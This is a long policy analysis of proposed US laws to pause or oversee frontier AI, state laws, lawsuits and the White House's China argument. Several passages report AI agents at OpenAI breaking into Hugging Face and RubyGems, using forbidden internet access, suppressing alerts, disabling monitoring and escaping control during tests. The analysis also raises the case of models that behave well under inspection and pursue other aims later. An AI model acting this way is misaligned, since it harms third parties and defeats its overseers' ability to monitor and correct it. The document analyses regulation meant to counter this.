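Sixteen H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second in training, so they would need 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. A developer with a hidden group of chips just under the size limit could therefore run small experiments easily, but a forbidden training run would require years or many such groups working together.

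Small experiments can still produce better methods that would make runs below the limit more dangerous, so the agreement also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. If a country stayed outside the agreement and kept building, members could respond with measures from trade restrictions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

Scher and colleagues believe these limits would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted them now. They concede that new methods of AI development could make the limits less effective, and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Even if the agreement worked, it would have serious drawbacks. General-purpose AI would stop getting more capable, researchers in a large field would lose the freedom to pursue and publish some of their ideas, and governments would gain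 intrusive powers of inspection.

The threat of force is the hardest part to accept. The agreement includes it because one country that stays out could defeat the agreement's purpose, but attacking a nuclear power's data centres might start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent. Whether that risk is reasonable depends on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. MIRI's staff consider it very likely, so they recommend measures that would look reckless to someone who puts the chance at 1%.

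### Work abroad

The Sanders–Casar bill would take effect whether or not other countries joined. Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement because they fear the work would move elsewhere. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites two AI executives who attached the same condition to their support for slowing down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms.

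The bill reduces this danger in two ways. It forbids funding a banned system, so an American investor couldn't pay a foreign company to build one. It also makes export controls part of American policy against superintelligence abroad, and these could deny foreign developers some of the chips they need. Neither measure would stop a foreign government that had its own money and enough chips.

An American pause would still give governments some time to negotiate. If the best foreign developer were eight months behind and made half its progress by learning from American models, it would need about 16 months without new ones to reach the point where the American companies had stopped. If negotiations failed, the United States would have to choose between ending the pause and letting someone else take the lead. The Trump administration already treats any American pause as a gift to China.

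### The largest companies

A charter system could protect the biggest companies, as critics often say of regulation, particularly if officials came to rely on those companies for technical advice. But a developer that spends less than $17 million on a training run would stay below the pause limit, and the largest companies would have the most to lose from dissolution.

The pause could even help smaller rivals. The leaders would be unable to train larger models, so as everyone's methods improved, other developers would gradually catch up with what is possible just under the limit. The leaders would benefit instead if the department issued the first charters to them and took years to consider anyone else. The effect on competition would therefore depend largely on how the department handled applications, and the sponsors' summary gives little detail about that.

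### Delayed benefits

A pause would also delay any benefits more capable AI might bring, above all in medicine. Some of this work could continue. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with less than a thousandth of the computing power that would trigger the pause. But general-purpose models also contribute to science, and some hoped-for discoveries may require larger systems than the bill allows.

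The loss has to be weighed against the reduction in risk. If a five-year pause meant that a million people a year died who would otherwise have lived, five million more people would die. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would have to lower the probability of extinction by only 0.06 percentage points to save as many. It wouldn't lower the probability at all if people waited five years and then built the same system in the same way, so its value depends on what researchers and governments achieve in the meantime. The permanent ban is harder to defend on these grounds, because it would also give up the benefits of a safe superintelligence.

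### The jump at the end of a pause

Another objection is that a pause could make later progress more sudden, because companies would go on accumulating chips, as in Gan's model. At the threefold annual growth Kwa estimates, they would have 27 times as much computing power after three years. Better methods might also make each operation up to 27 times as useful, for a combined gain of about 700 times. A company could then advance several generations of models in one step, with no chance to learn from the ones in between.

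This is an upper limit, because companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models, and methods would improve more slowly without large experiments. The department could also lift the pause gradually, granting charters first for models slightly larger than existing ones and testing each before allowing the next. The bill's system of charters and prior approval would allow this but not guarantee it.

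The data-centre bill that Sanders proposed in March with Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat, New York) would more directly limit how much computing power companies could stockpile during the pause. It would stop data-centre construction and expansion until Congress passes an AI safety law. The two bills would therefore work better together than the September bill would alone. But they would also limit the growth of services that use existing models, because data centres run those models for customers as well as training new ones.

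### The 2026 campaign and the bill's prospects

Sanders wanted AI to become an issue in the November elections. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan with Sanders' endorsement, backed a pause. Other Democrats stopped short of supporting a pause. On the day of the unveiling, Rep. Ro Khanna of California called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would not require anyone to halt development.

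The idea might attract some support on the right. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, are already allied in opposing data centres. Bannon also signed the October 2025 statement. But opposition to data centres is weak evidence of support for this bill, since many opponents are worried about electricity costs and would gain little from a ban on superintelligence.

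AI safety groups reacted differently to the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but did not endorse the ban and called for a more measured approach. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes before then.

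Casar has already turned to a narrower proposal. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with RSI, and he thought it might win Republican votes. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, but Reason found that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

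A narrower bill could avoid part of the difficulty by regulating what companies do instead of what their models can do. For example, it might forbid companies from letting AI agents design and train a new model without a person's approval at each stage. A developer would know in advance whether it was complying, and it could keep using the same model for medicine or ordinary programming. Inspectors would still have to find out what agents were doing inside a company, and approval might become a formality if a few people were responsible for thousands of agents.

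## The FRONTIER Act, state laws and lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act, by Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let companies keep developing more capable models if they publish safety plans, report serious incidents and admit outside inspectors. California, New York and Illinois already require some of this, and the bill would override their laws. Other critics of the companies have sued under older laws that don't mention AI.

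### The June draft and the July bill

On 4 June Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, judged it the best and most serious AI safety bill so far. The draft would have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) an annual budget of $100 million. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also lists provisions on cybersecurity, AI education, fraud and the energy efficiency of data centres.

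The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. It grew out of the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), but it keeps only the rules for frontier developers. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, while the Act would block a narrower set of laws with no end date. The bill also lacks the draft's section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. That is a loss because employees may be the first to learn that a company is hiding a danger.

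### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the limit in the Sanders–Casar pause. A company's duties increase with its revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Duties |
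|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a risk framework, register, pay for a yearly audit and report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

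A company moves to a higher tier only if it passes both financial thresholds. A startup that had spent $20 billion on superintelligence but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the law would miss increasingly capable models as training methods improve.

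The model card, a report on each new model, describes the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of the developer's risk tests. The framework sets out which results the company would treat as dangerous and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example. California already requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the bill would require this nationwide.

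The bill would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Such incidents include loss of control and the theft of a model's weights. If OpenAI's research model was above the computing threshold, its report on the Hugging Face break-in would have been due by 23 July, twelve days earlier than under the House kill switch bill. OpenAI also couldn't have argued that the agents were still taking a test, because this bill exempts testing only when the incident is a model deceiving its developer. The bill does not define "loss of control". On a strict reading, OpenAI would have had to report the forbidden internet access that its staff noticed in late May, about six weeks before the attack.

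### Auditors and assessors

The yearly audit would check whether a large developer had kept to its own framework. The assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation (IVO), would judge whether the framework was good enough. For example, a company that promised to test each model for one day, and did so, would pass the audit, but an IVO could find that one day was too short.

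An IVO would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain its response, and the IVO another seven to comment on it. The bill does not expressly require the company to make the recommended changes, although in June an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final version would. The under secretary would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might require companies to make the changes, but the phrase may refer to faults in the IVOs' own work.

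Each company would choose its own IVO, so a lenient IVO might attract more clients. The bill counters this by revoking an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had found the fault and recommended an adequate fix. An IVO would have almost nothing else to lose, because the bill also shields it from nearly every lawsuit.

The safety standard is a harder problem because an IVO must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If it put the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000, it would have to weigh 8 million expected deaths against the model's possible benefits to medicine and the economy. Another IVO with a slightly different estimate could approve the same model, and published estimates of extinction risk differ by much more than that.

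### A power to stop development

A little-noticed part of the bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years.

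This bill would let the secretary act before an incident, which the House kill switch bill would not. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident, including evading human control. A secretary who agreed with Evan Hubinger that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone could argue that this test was already met, and stop a company's most advanced work for 90 days at a time. A court might read "imminent" more strictly. Still, the bill would give an administration that wanted a pause a legal basis for one, although its sponsors present it as friendly to innovation.

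The order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, which would prevent one obvious way of evading it. Companies would have little protection against a mistaken provisional order. They could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, but courts couldn't review the order until a final one replaced it, unless the company claimed that the law was unconstitutional.

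The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it did against Anthropic's models in June. Any other law giving such a power would have to refer to this one, so Congress would have to amend the kill switch bill to pass both.

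### The three state laws

All three state laws protect whistleblowers and require developers to publish safety information and report incidents. Only Illinois requires outside audits, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The table gives the main differences.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
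| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers, on similar thresholds | Large frontier developers |
| What they publish | A risk framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Much the same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, to the state's emergency services office | Within 72 hours, to the state | To the state |
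| Outside audits | No | No | Yes, of compliance with the company's own framework |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalties |

New York's law also creates a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the text published by the State Senate. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, which none of the three states requires.

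### The dispute over a federal override

The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or displace, some state AI laws. States could not impose their own rules on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general could also receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

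The sponsors want to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, which could require a company to satisfy many different regulators before releasing one model. The existing laws are so similar that this is a weak objection to them, but it is a better argument about future laws in other states, which might conflict.

Many state officials object to any federal override of state AI laws. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed an earlier attempt to add an override to a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). They argued that states must be free to use existing laws and devise new ones. Byron Donalds, the leading Republican candidate for governor of Florida at the time, also disagreed with President Trump about overriding state laws, Transformer reports.

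Safety groups were divided over the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed it. Hashim points out that the draft would stop states from tightening their frontier laws, so any improvement would have to come from Congress, which had passed nothing. The policy writer Anton Leicht thought the trade was worthwhile because it would start building the federal expertise that stronger rules will need, and because waiting for a better bill would use up time. TensorFeed's *Great American AI Act preemption* objected that the draft would replace California's penalties with weaker federal duties. The July bill largely addresses this objection, since its penalties of up to $1 million a day and its IVOs go beyond anything in the three states' laws.

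But the override would begin on the day the bill became law, while companies would not have to publish frameworks or undergo audits until a year later. For much of that year, a developer might have no legal duty to do either. Congress could fix this by delaying the override until the federal duties start. An expiry date, like the one in the June draft, would also give Congress a reason to revisit a law that could soon be out of date.

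### Hassabis's standards body

In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test advanced models before companies release them. It could develop technical expertise faster than a government department, and every company would face the same tests. Its value would depend on whether it could stop failed models from being released. In its June policy blueprint, OpenAI accepted mandatory testing by CAISI but argued that CAISI should not be able to "approve or block deployments". The Trump administration's testing scheme is voluntary.

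Testing before release also comes too late for dangers that arise inside a company, as the Hugging Face break-in did. Testers would have to examine models during training and before internal use to address these dangers. The FRONTIER Act is stronger on this point because its IVOs would also assess risks from internal use.

Who runs the body also matters, because an industry that writes its own test can make it easy to pass and expensive for newcomers to take. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly setting up a self-regulatory standards organisation.

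### Regulation in public, lobbying in private

Critics accuse companies of calling for regulation while working to prevent it. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken audit proposals in several states. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also given money to Leading the Future, a political spending group that favours rapid AI development. Transformer reports that the group ran fake social media accounts, including one posing as a violent anti-AI activist. The group's nonprofit arm called them parody accounts run by an outside vendor.

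OpenAI replied that it does not direct Leading the Future or have insight into its operations, and that groups campaigning on AI should not use such tactics. Sam Altman said he would "love to see money out of politics", but defended Brockman's donations as a way to fight back against competitors. Anthropic backs a rival group, Public First, which favours safety rules. Leading the Future was set up first, however, which weakens Altman's defence.

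OpenAI says it wants rules that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A sincere preference for one federal law over many state laws doesn't explain why a company would try to weaken audits in particular, since an audit of the same framework could satisfy several states. The charge also doesn't apply equally to all companies, since Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed.

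### The argument that existing law is enough

Some critics on the left think Congress does not need a new law. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, a September article in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued that Coxon's warning had set off a "mass panic", the worst conditions for making policy. They said governments could use existing laws instead. They also shared the suspicion that the companies wanted a slowdown to save money, and described plans to coordinate one as "cartelization".

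General laws do have advantages. They are already in force, and they cover a company whatever its revenue or computing power. Courts can order a company to hand over documents and to change its behaviour before anyone else is hurt. Federal regulators have some of these powers too. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

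The threat of paying damages works less well against the largest risks. Suppose an AI project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected cost of $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion, and it may proceed when it should not. If everyone died, the company would pay nothing. Existing law can help prevent extinction only by stopping dangerous conduct in advance, and the plaintiffs in two lawsuits filed in November are asking a court to do that.

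### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Alliance's head had declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban weeks earlier.

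The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that their complaint challenges. Two are recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people at most tasks). The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers and systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares.

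First, the nonprofits must prove that they lost money or property because of the companies' practices, as this law requires of private plaintiffs. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a medical association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. The nonprofits will have to show that each defendant caused such a loss, and that they did not divert the resources just to prepare the lawsuit.

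They must then show that frontier development is unlawful or unfair, or creates a nuisance. They could do this by proving that the companies are creating an unreasonable danger, and they don't have to prove that AI will probably kill everyone. Most people would consider even a 10% chance of extinction unreasonable. But the judge would need evidence that the danger is real, and there is no way to check an extinction estimate.

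The complaint cites Dario Amodei's 25% estimate of a very bad outcome and Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Swenson also recalls Elon Musk's 2023 warning of "civilization destruction". Courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it, and these statements make it hard for the companies to claim they never considered the danger. They are much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Altman made his remark months before OpenAI was founded and added that there would be great companies in the meantime, so OpenAI's lawyers can call it a joke. If such statements help win the case, executives will have a reason to stop warning the public.

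Even a judge who accepted all this might refuse the order. California courts can decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex questions of economic policy that they think belong to legislators, and whether to halt a major industry looks like one. The complaint argues that no other industry may treat unsafe products that "could kill us all" as inevitable. A court could more easily justify and enforce a narrower order, such as a ban on running agents without adequate isolation. The separate antitrust suit, by contrast, accuses OpenAI, Anthropic and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down.

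### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court over the Hugging Face break-in. Bonta alleges that the company ignored warning signs, monitored its tests badly and misled the public about safety. He relies on the same two areas of law as the nonprofits, but asks for much less. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up profits from them and pay penalties.

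To prove deception, Bonta needs to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead ordinary people. He does not have to show that OpenAI intended to mislead them or that California lost money. His best evidence may be that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. The difference matters most if OpenAI had implied that its public account was complete. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

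The nuisance claim requires more, because California must prove that OpenAI's conduct substantially and unreasonably interfered with a public right. OpenAI can answer that the agents attacked one company and reached only five customer datasets there. The state will probably reply that the same failures could next affect a hospital or a power grid. In a partial precedent from 2017, a California appeals court held paint makers responsible for promoting lead paint they knew to be dangerous. But the lead was already in people's homes, while most of the harm Bonta fears has yet to happen.

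Much will depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The record favours the state on this point, because OpenAI staff noticed the message board in May and investigated a security alert in June. Wimbish and Dayen also cite a report that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, two months before Hugging Face. The state could use that attack as proof of a warning only if it showed that OpenAI knew about it in time.

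OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and points to the detailed reports and new safeguards it produced after the break-in. These arguments may persuade a judge that a strict order is unnecessary, but they do not address the charge about earlier statements, and a problem common to a whole industry can still be unlawful.

The size of the financial penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state has sued both OpenAI's company and its foundation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe up to $400,000 in total. If each Californian who saw a misleading claim counted as one, and 10 million people saw one, the total could reach $50 billion. A court order to isolate and monitor agents properly would probably do more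 for safety than either penalty.

### Effect on the risk of extinction

These measures mainly make it harder for companies to hide or neglect known faults. They would help with incidents like the one in July, where people inside OpenAI had seen warnings and not acted on them. They would help much less with a system that behaves well under inspection and later pursues another aim, because an IVO would have no better way of detecting this than the developers do.

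Even a small improvement in safety could prevent many deaths. The earlier illustrative calculation gave a risk of 11.2%, assuming a 0.4 chance that superintelligence escapes control. If audits and incident reports cut that chance by a tenth, to 0.36, the risk would fall to 10.1%. Nine-tenths of the risk would remain, but there would be about 90 million fewer expected deaths.

The FRONTIER Act might also take effect too late. If Congress passed it at the end of December 2026, the rules for licensing IVOs would be due in late June 2027. Even if the under secretary licensed the first IVO at once, the largest companies would have until mid-2028 to hire one. The AI Futures Project expects that in 2027 AI will be able to replace the best human researchers. Only the secretary's emergency power would be available immediately, and the administration would have to be willing to use it.

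Lawsuits can also take years, though some plaintiffs have asked for faster or broader orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, Claims Journal reports. Eight other states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT users, and want courts to forbid OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. No developer can currently ensure that, so the order would effectively ban recursive self-improvement at OpenAI but not at its competitors.

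## The White House, China and the argument against pausing

The executive branch could slow AI development sooner than a court could, but the Trump administration says competition with China rules out a pause. On 8 September 2026, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Axios reports that he added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters".

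### The case at its strongest

Bessent's argument depends on three claims: China would keep developing AI during an American pause, it is close enough to overtake the United States, and keeping the lead matters more than the risk of losing control of AI. If all three are true, an American pause would move the danger to a country where American officials know less and can't order anyone to stop.

Bessent also thinks the lead gives the United States bargaining power. Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reports that he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI in a June speech. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词* (2026) adds that he ranked this risk above safety and unemployment, and said China was willing to discuss AI only because America was in front. On this view, a country that stops first removes its rivals' main reason to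 negotiate.

In October Bessent also raised concerns about the models that Chinese developers publish for anyone to download. He described them as "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones but "without guardrails", according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. These models would remain available during an American pause. People who protect hospitals and power grids may want better AI than their attackers have. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI finds this the most persuasive reason to keep training smarter models.

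### Whether China would continue

Chinese officials have called for limits on AI but have not publicly offered to pause. A government can support guardrails and still want its companies to build more capable models. In May, after President Trump visited Beijing, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should work together on developing and governing AI. In September, China and Europe were calling for guardrails while Trump dismissed the danger, according to Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026).

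A country in second place also has a reason to refuse a freeze, because it would stay second. Bessent is therefore probably right that China would continue if the United States stopped alone and asked for nothing in return. China's response to a mutual pause is harder to predict, because there is no public sign that Washington has offered one. Chinese officials could also reverse Bessent's argument, quoting him as evidence that the Americans won't pause and saying that China therefore can't.

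Brown reports that the Chinese government fears AI could weaken the Communist Party's control over information, and that China's spy chief warned in September of "cognitive" warfare against the state. Bessent says Chinese officials did not realise how powerful their country's open models were. He thinks they took the technology more seriously after Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

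These fears are mostly about politics and leaks, and China could respond to them by censoring its models without slowing development. But a ruling party so concerned with control is unlikely to want a system that obeys nobody, so the two governments share at least one interest, even if they trust each other very little.

### How far behind China is

According to Curtis in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, Bessent said in April that American AI was only three to six months ahead. But he rejected the suggestion that China was catching up rapidly. His later figure of 80% or 90% can't be converted into months, because a model may score nearly as well as its rival on short tests and still fail at much longer tasks.

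If Bessent's April estimate still holds and Chinese developers keep up their pace, they would reach the current American level after three to six months of an American pause, or six to twelve months if half of their progress came from learning from new American models. A pause of a few weeks would therefore erase only part of the American lead, but a pause of several years would almost certainly erase all of it unless China also stopped.

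OpenAI's experience that summer fits this estimate. Despite its partial pause after the Hugging Face break-in, it released Astra, a model with major gains in science and coding, on 3 September. One company's partial pause is weak evidence of how a national pause would go, but it shows that a leading developer can briefly stop some work without obvious damage to its position.

China's access to chips also affects how fast it could catch up. The United States blocks exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, with a rare exemption for Nvidia's H200, as 观察者网 notes. The H200 does about as many operations per second as the H100 and has more memory, so it is useful for training large models, though well behind Nvidia's newest chips. It is strange to sell Chinese developers chips that help them catch up if a Chinese lead would be as disastrous as Bessent says. Supporters of the sales argue that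 they keep those developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Chinese chipmakers. The sales may eventually help American companies, but they also make any American pause riskier in the short run.

A more sophisticated argument for racing is that the United States should first build a longer lead and then use it to work on safety. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and its developers progress twice as fast as China's for a year. At the end of that year, China would need 18 months at its own pace to reach the American level, so the United States could pause for much longer without falling behind.

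METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled makes such an acceleration conceivable, although Chinese developers may automate their research too. They might also steal the new models, which would erase the lead at once. The plan would require American companies to rush through the stage that most frightens their own researchers, when AI begins to build its successors. No American official or company has promised to use a longer lead this way.

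### The lead and the risk of losing control

Critics of Bessent's argument reply that a country gains power from AI only if the AI does what that country wants, and that if nobody can control a system, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else. Pachocki likewise wrote that racing to build such a system "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

The administration could answer that China would build the same system anyway, so Americans would face the danger without any say in how developers handled it. This is a good argument against a pause by one country. But being first makes people safer only if American developers are more likely than Chinese ones to keep control of the system, and developers hurrying to stay ahead have less time to learn how to do that.

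A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose American officials assign a value of 100 to a future in which America leads and people keep control of AI, 40 to one in which China leads and people keep control, and 0 to one in which people lose control. In the table, each country's chance of leading stays the same if both race or both slow down.

| | Chance of losing control | Chance that America leads, if people keep control | Average value |
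|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 30% | 80% | 62 |
| America stops alone | 20% | 0% | 32 |
| Both slow under a verified agreement | 10% | 80% | 79 |

With these numbers, racing is much better than stopping alone, as Bessent says, but slowing together is better than either. The order stays the same even if a Chinese lead is worth nothing, which is a literal reading of "nothing else matters". Racing is then worth 56, stopping alone 0, and slowing together 72. The argument against pausing doesn't apply to a verified agreement, because China would have to stop too.

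If China cheated on the agreement successfully, the result would be like America stopping alone. If a Chinese lead is worth 40, the agreement is still better than racing as long as the chance of successful cheating is below about 37%. If it is worth nothing, the limit falls to about 22%, so officials who fear a Chinese lead more need better inspections. Governments could probably keep the chance below either limit for giant training runs, but perhaps not for research by AI agents on hidden chips.

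People who think a race would very probably end in disaster may prefer to pause even if China does not. If the chance of losing control were 70% in a race but 20% with China continuing alone, racing would be worth 26 and stopping alone 32. The 20% figure assumes that China would be more careful without a rival because it would no longer have to hurry. If the chance stayed at 70%, stopping alone would be worth 12.

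Bessent's argument is therefore strong against an immediate pause by the United States alone, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, but it does not apply to the July request for tools to slow all the leading developers together. Nolan reports that some experts want a deal like nuclear arms control, with limits on both sides and a way to check that each complies. The United States could start negotiating such a deal without first making its own companies pause.

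### The June order on voluntary testing

On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that he had abruptly dropped a nearly identical draft in late May, after the White House had invited AI executives to the signing ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), calls the June version scaled back and attributes the delay to concerns reportedly raised by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser.

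The order directs officials to test models' hacking abilities with classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to selected partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order also directs agencies to strengthen the government's computer systems and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

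It says nothing in its testing section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. BGR expects some people to dispute the length of the review but considers the voluntary scheme a workable start. Officials might learn early that a model is dangerous, and banks or power grid operators could get time to prepare for it.

The scheme would do much less about loss of control. Officials classify models by their ability to attack computers, so a model unusually good at AI research or at deceiving its developers would not qualify on those grounds. The review is also tied to a planned release, so it would have missed the internal research model behind most of the July break-in.

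### The summer restrictions

The administration began restricting AI models without waiting for the voluntary scheme, which officials had until 1 August to design. In June it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities. OpenAI had to divide that model into tiers with restricted access and delay its full release, according to Nolan.

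These decisions show that the government could already delay a model without a new law, and that it would accept some cost to American companies when it considered a model dangerous enough. Bessent said in October that reviews were still voluntary, but that the administration reserved the right to intervene if a company pressed ahead despite safety concerns.

But Anthropic and OpenAI could keep training their next models while releases were delayed, so the restrictions did little to reduce the American lead. They may even have protected it, because Chinese developers can't train their own models on the outputs of a model they can't use. The administration could therefore restrict releases and still believe that the country must not pause development.

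The restrictions also gave companies little guidance on how to avoid further ones. With a published standard, companies would know in advance which abilities were unacceptable and what they had to fix. Without one, officials could favour companies they liked or punish those they disliked. The emergency power in the kill switch bill carries the same risk.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On 14 September, six days after Bessent's remark, Trump denied that AI posed a serious danger to weigh against Chinese competition. He posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that day he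 told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over", according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026).

Trump also asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. One answer is that the companies are racing each other, so a rule that binds all of them hurts each one much less than slowing down alone would. Sacks, who still had influence with the president, blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated operation tied to the election.

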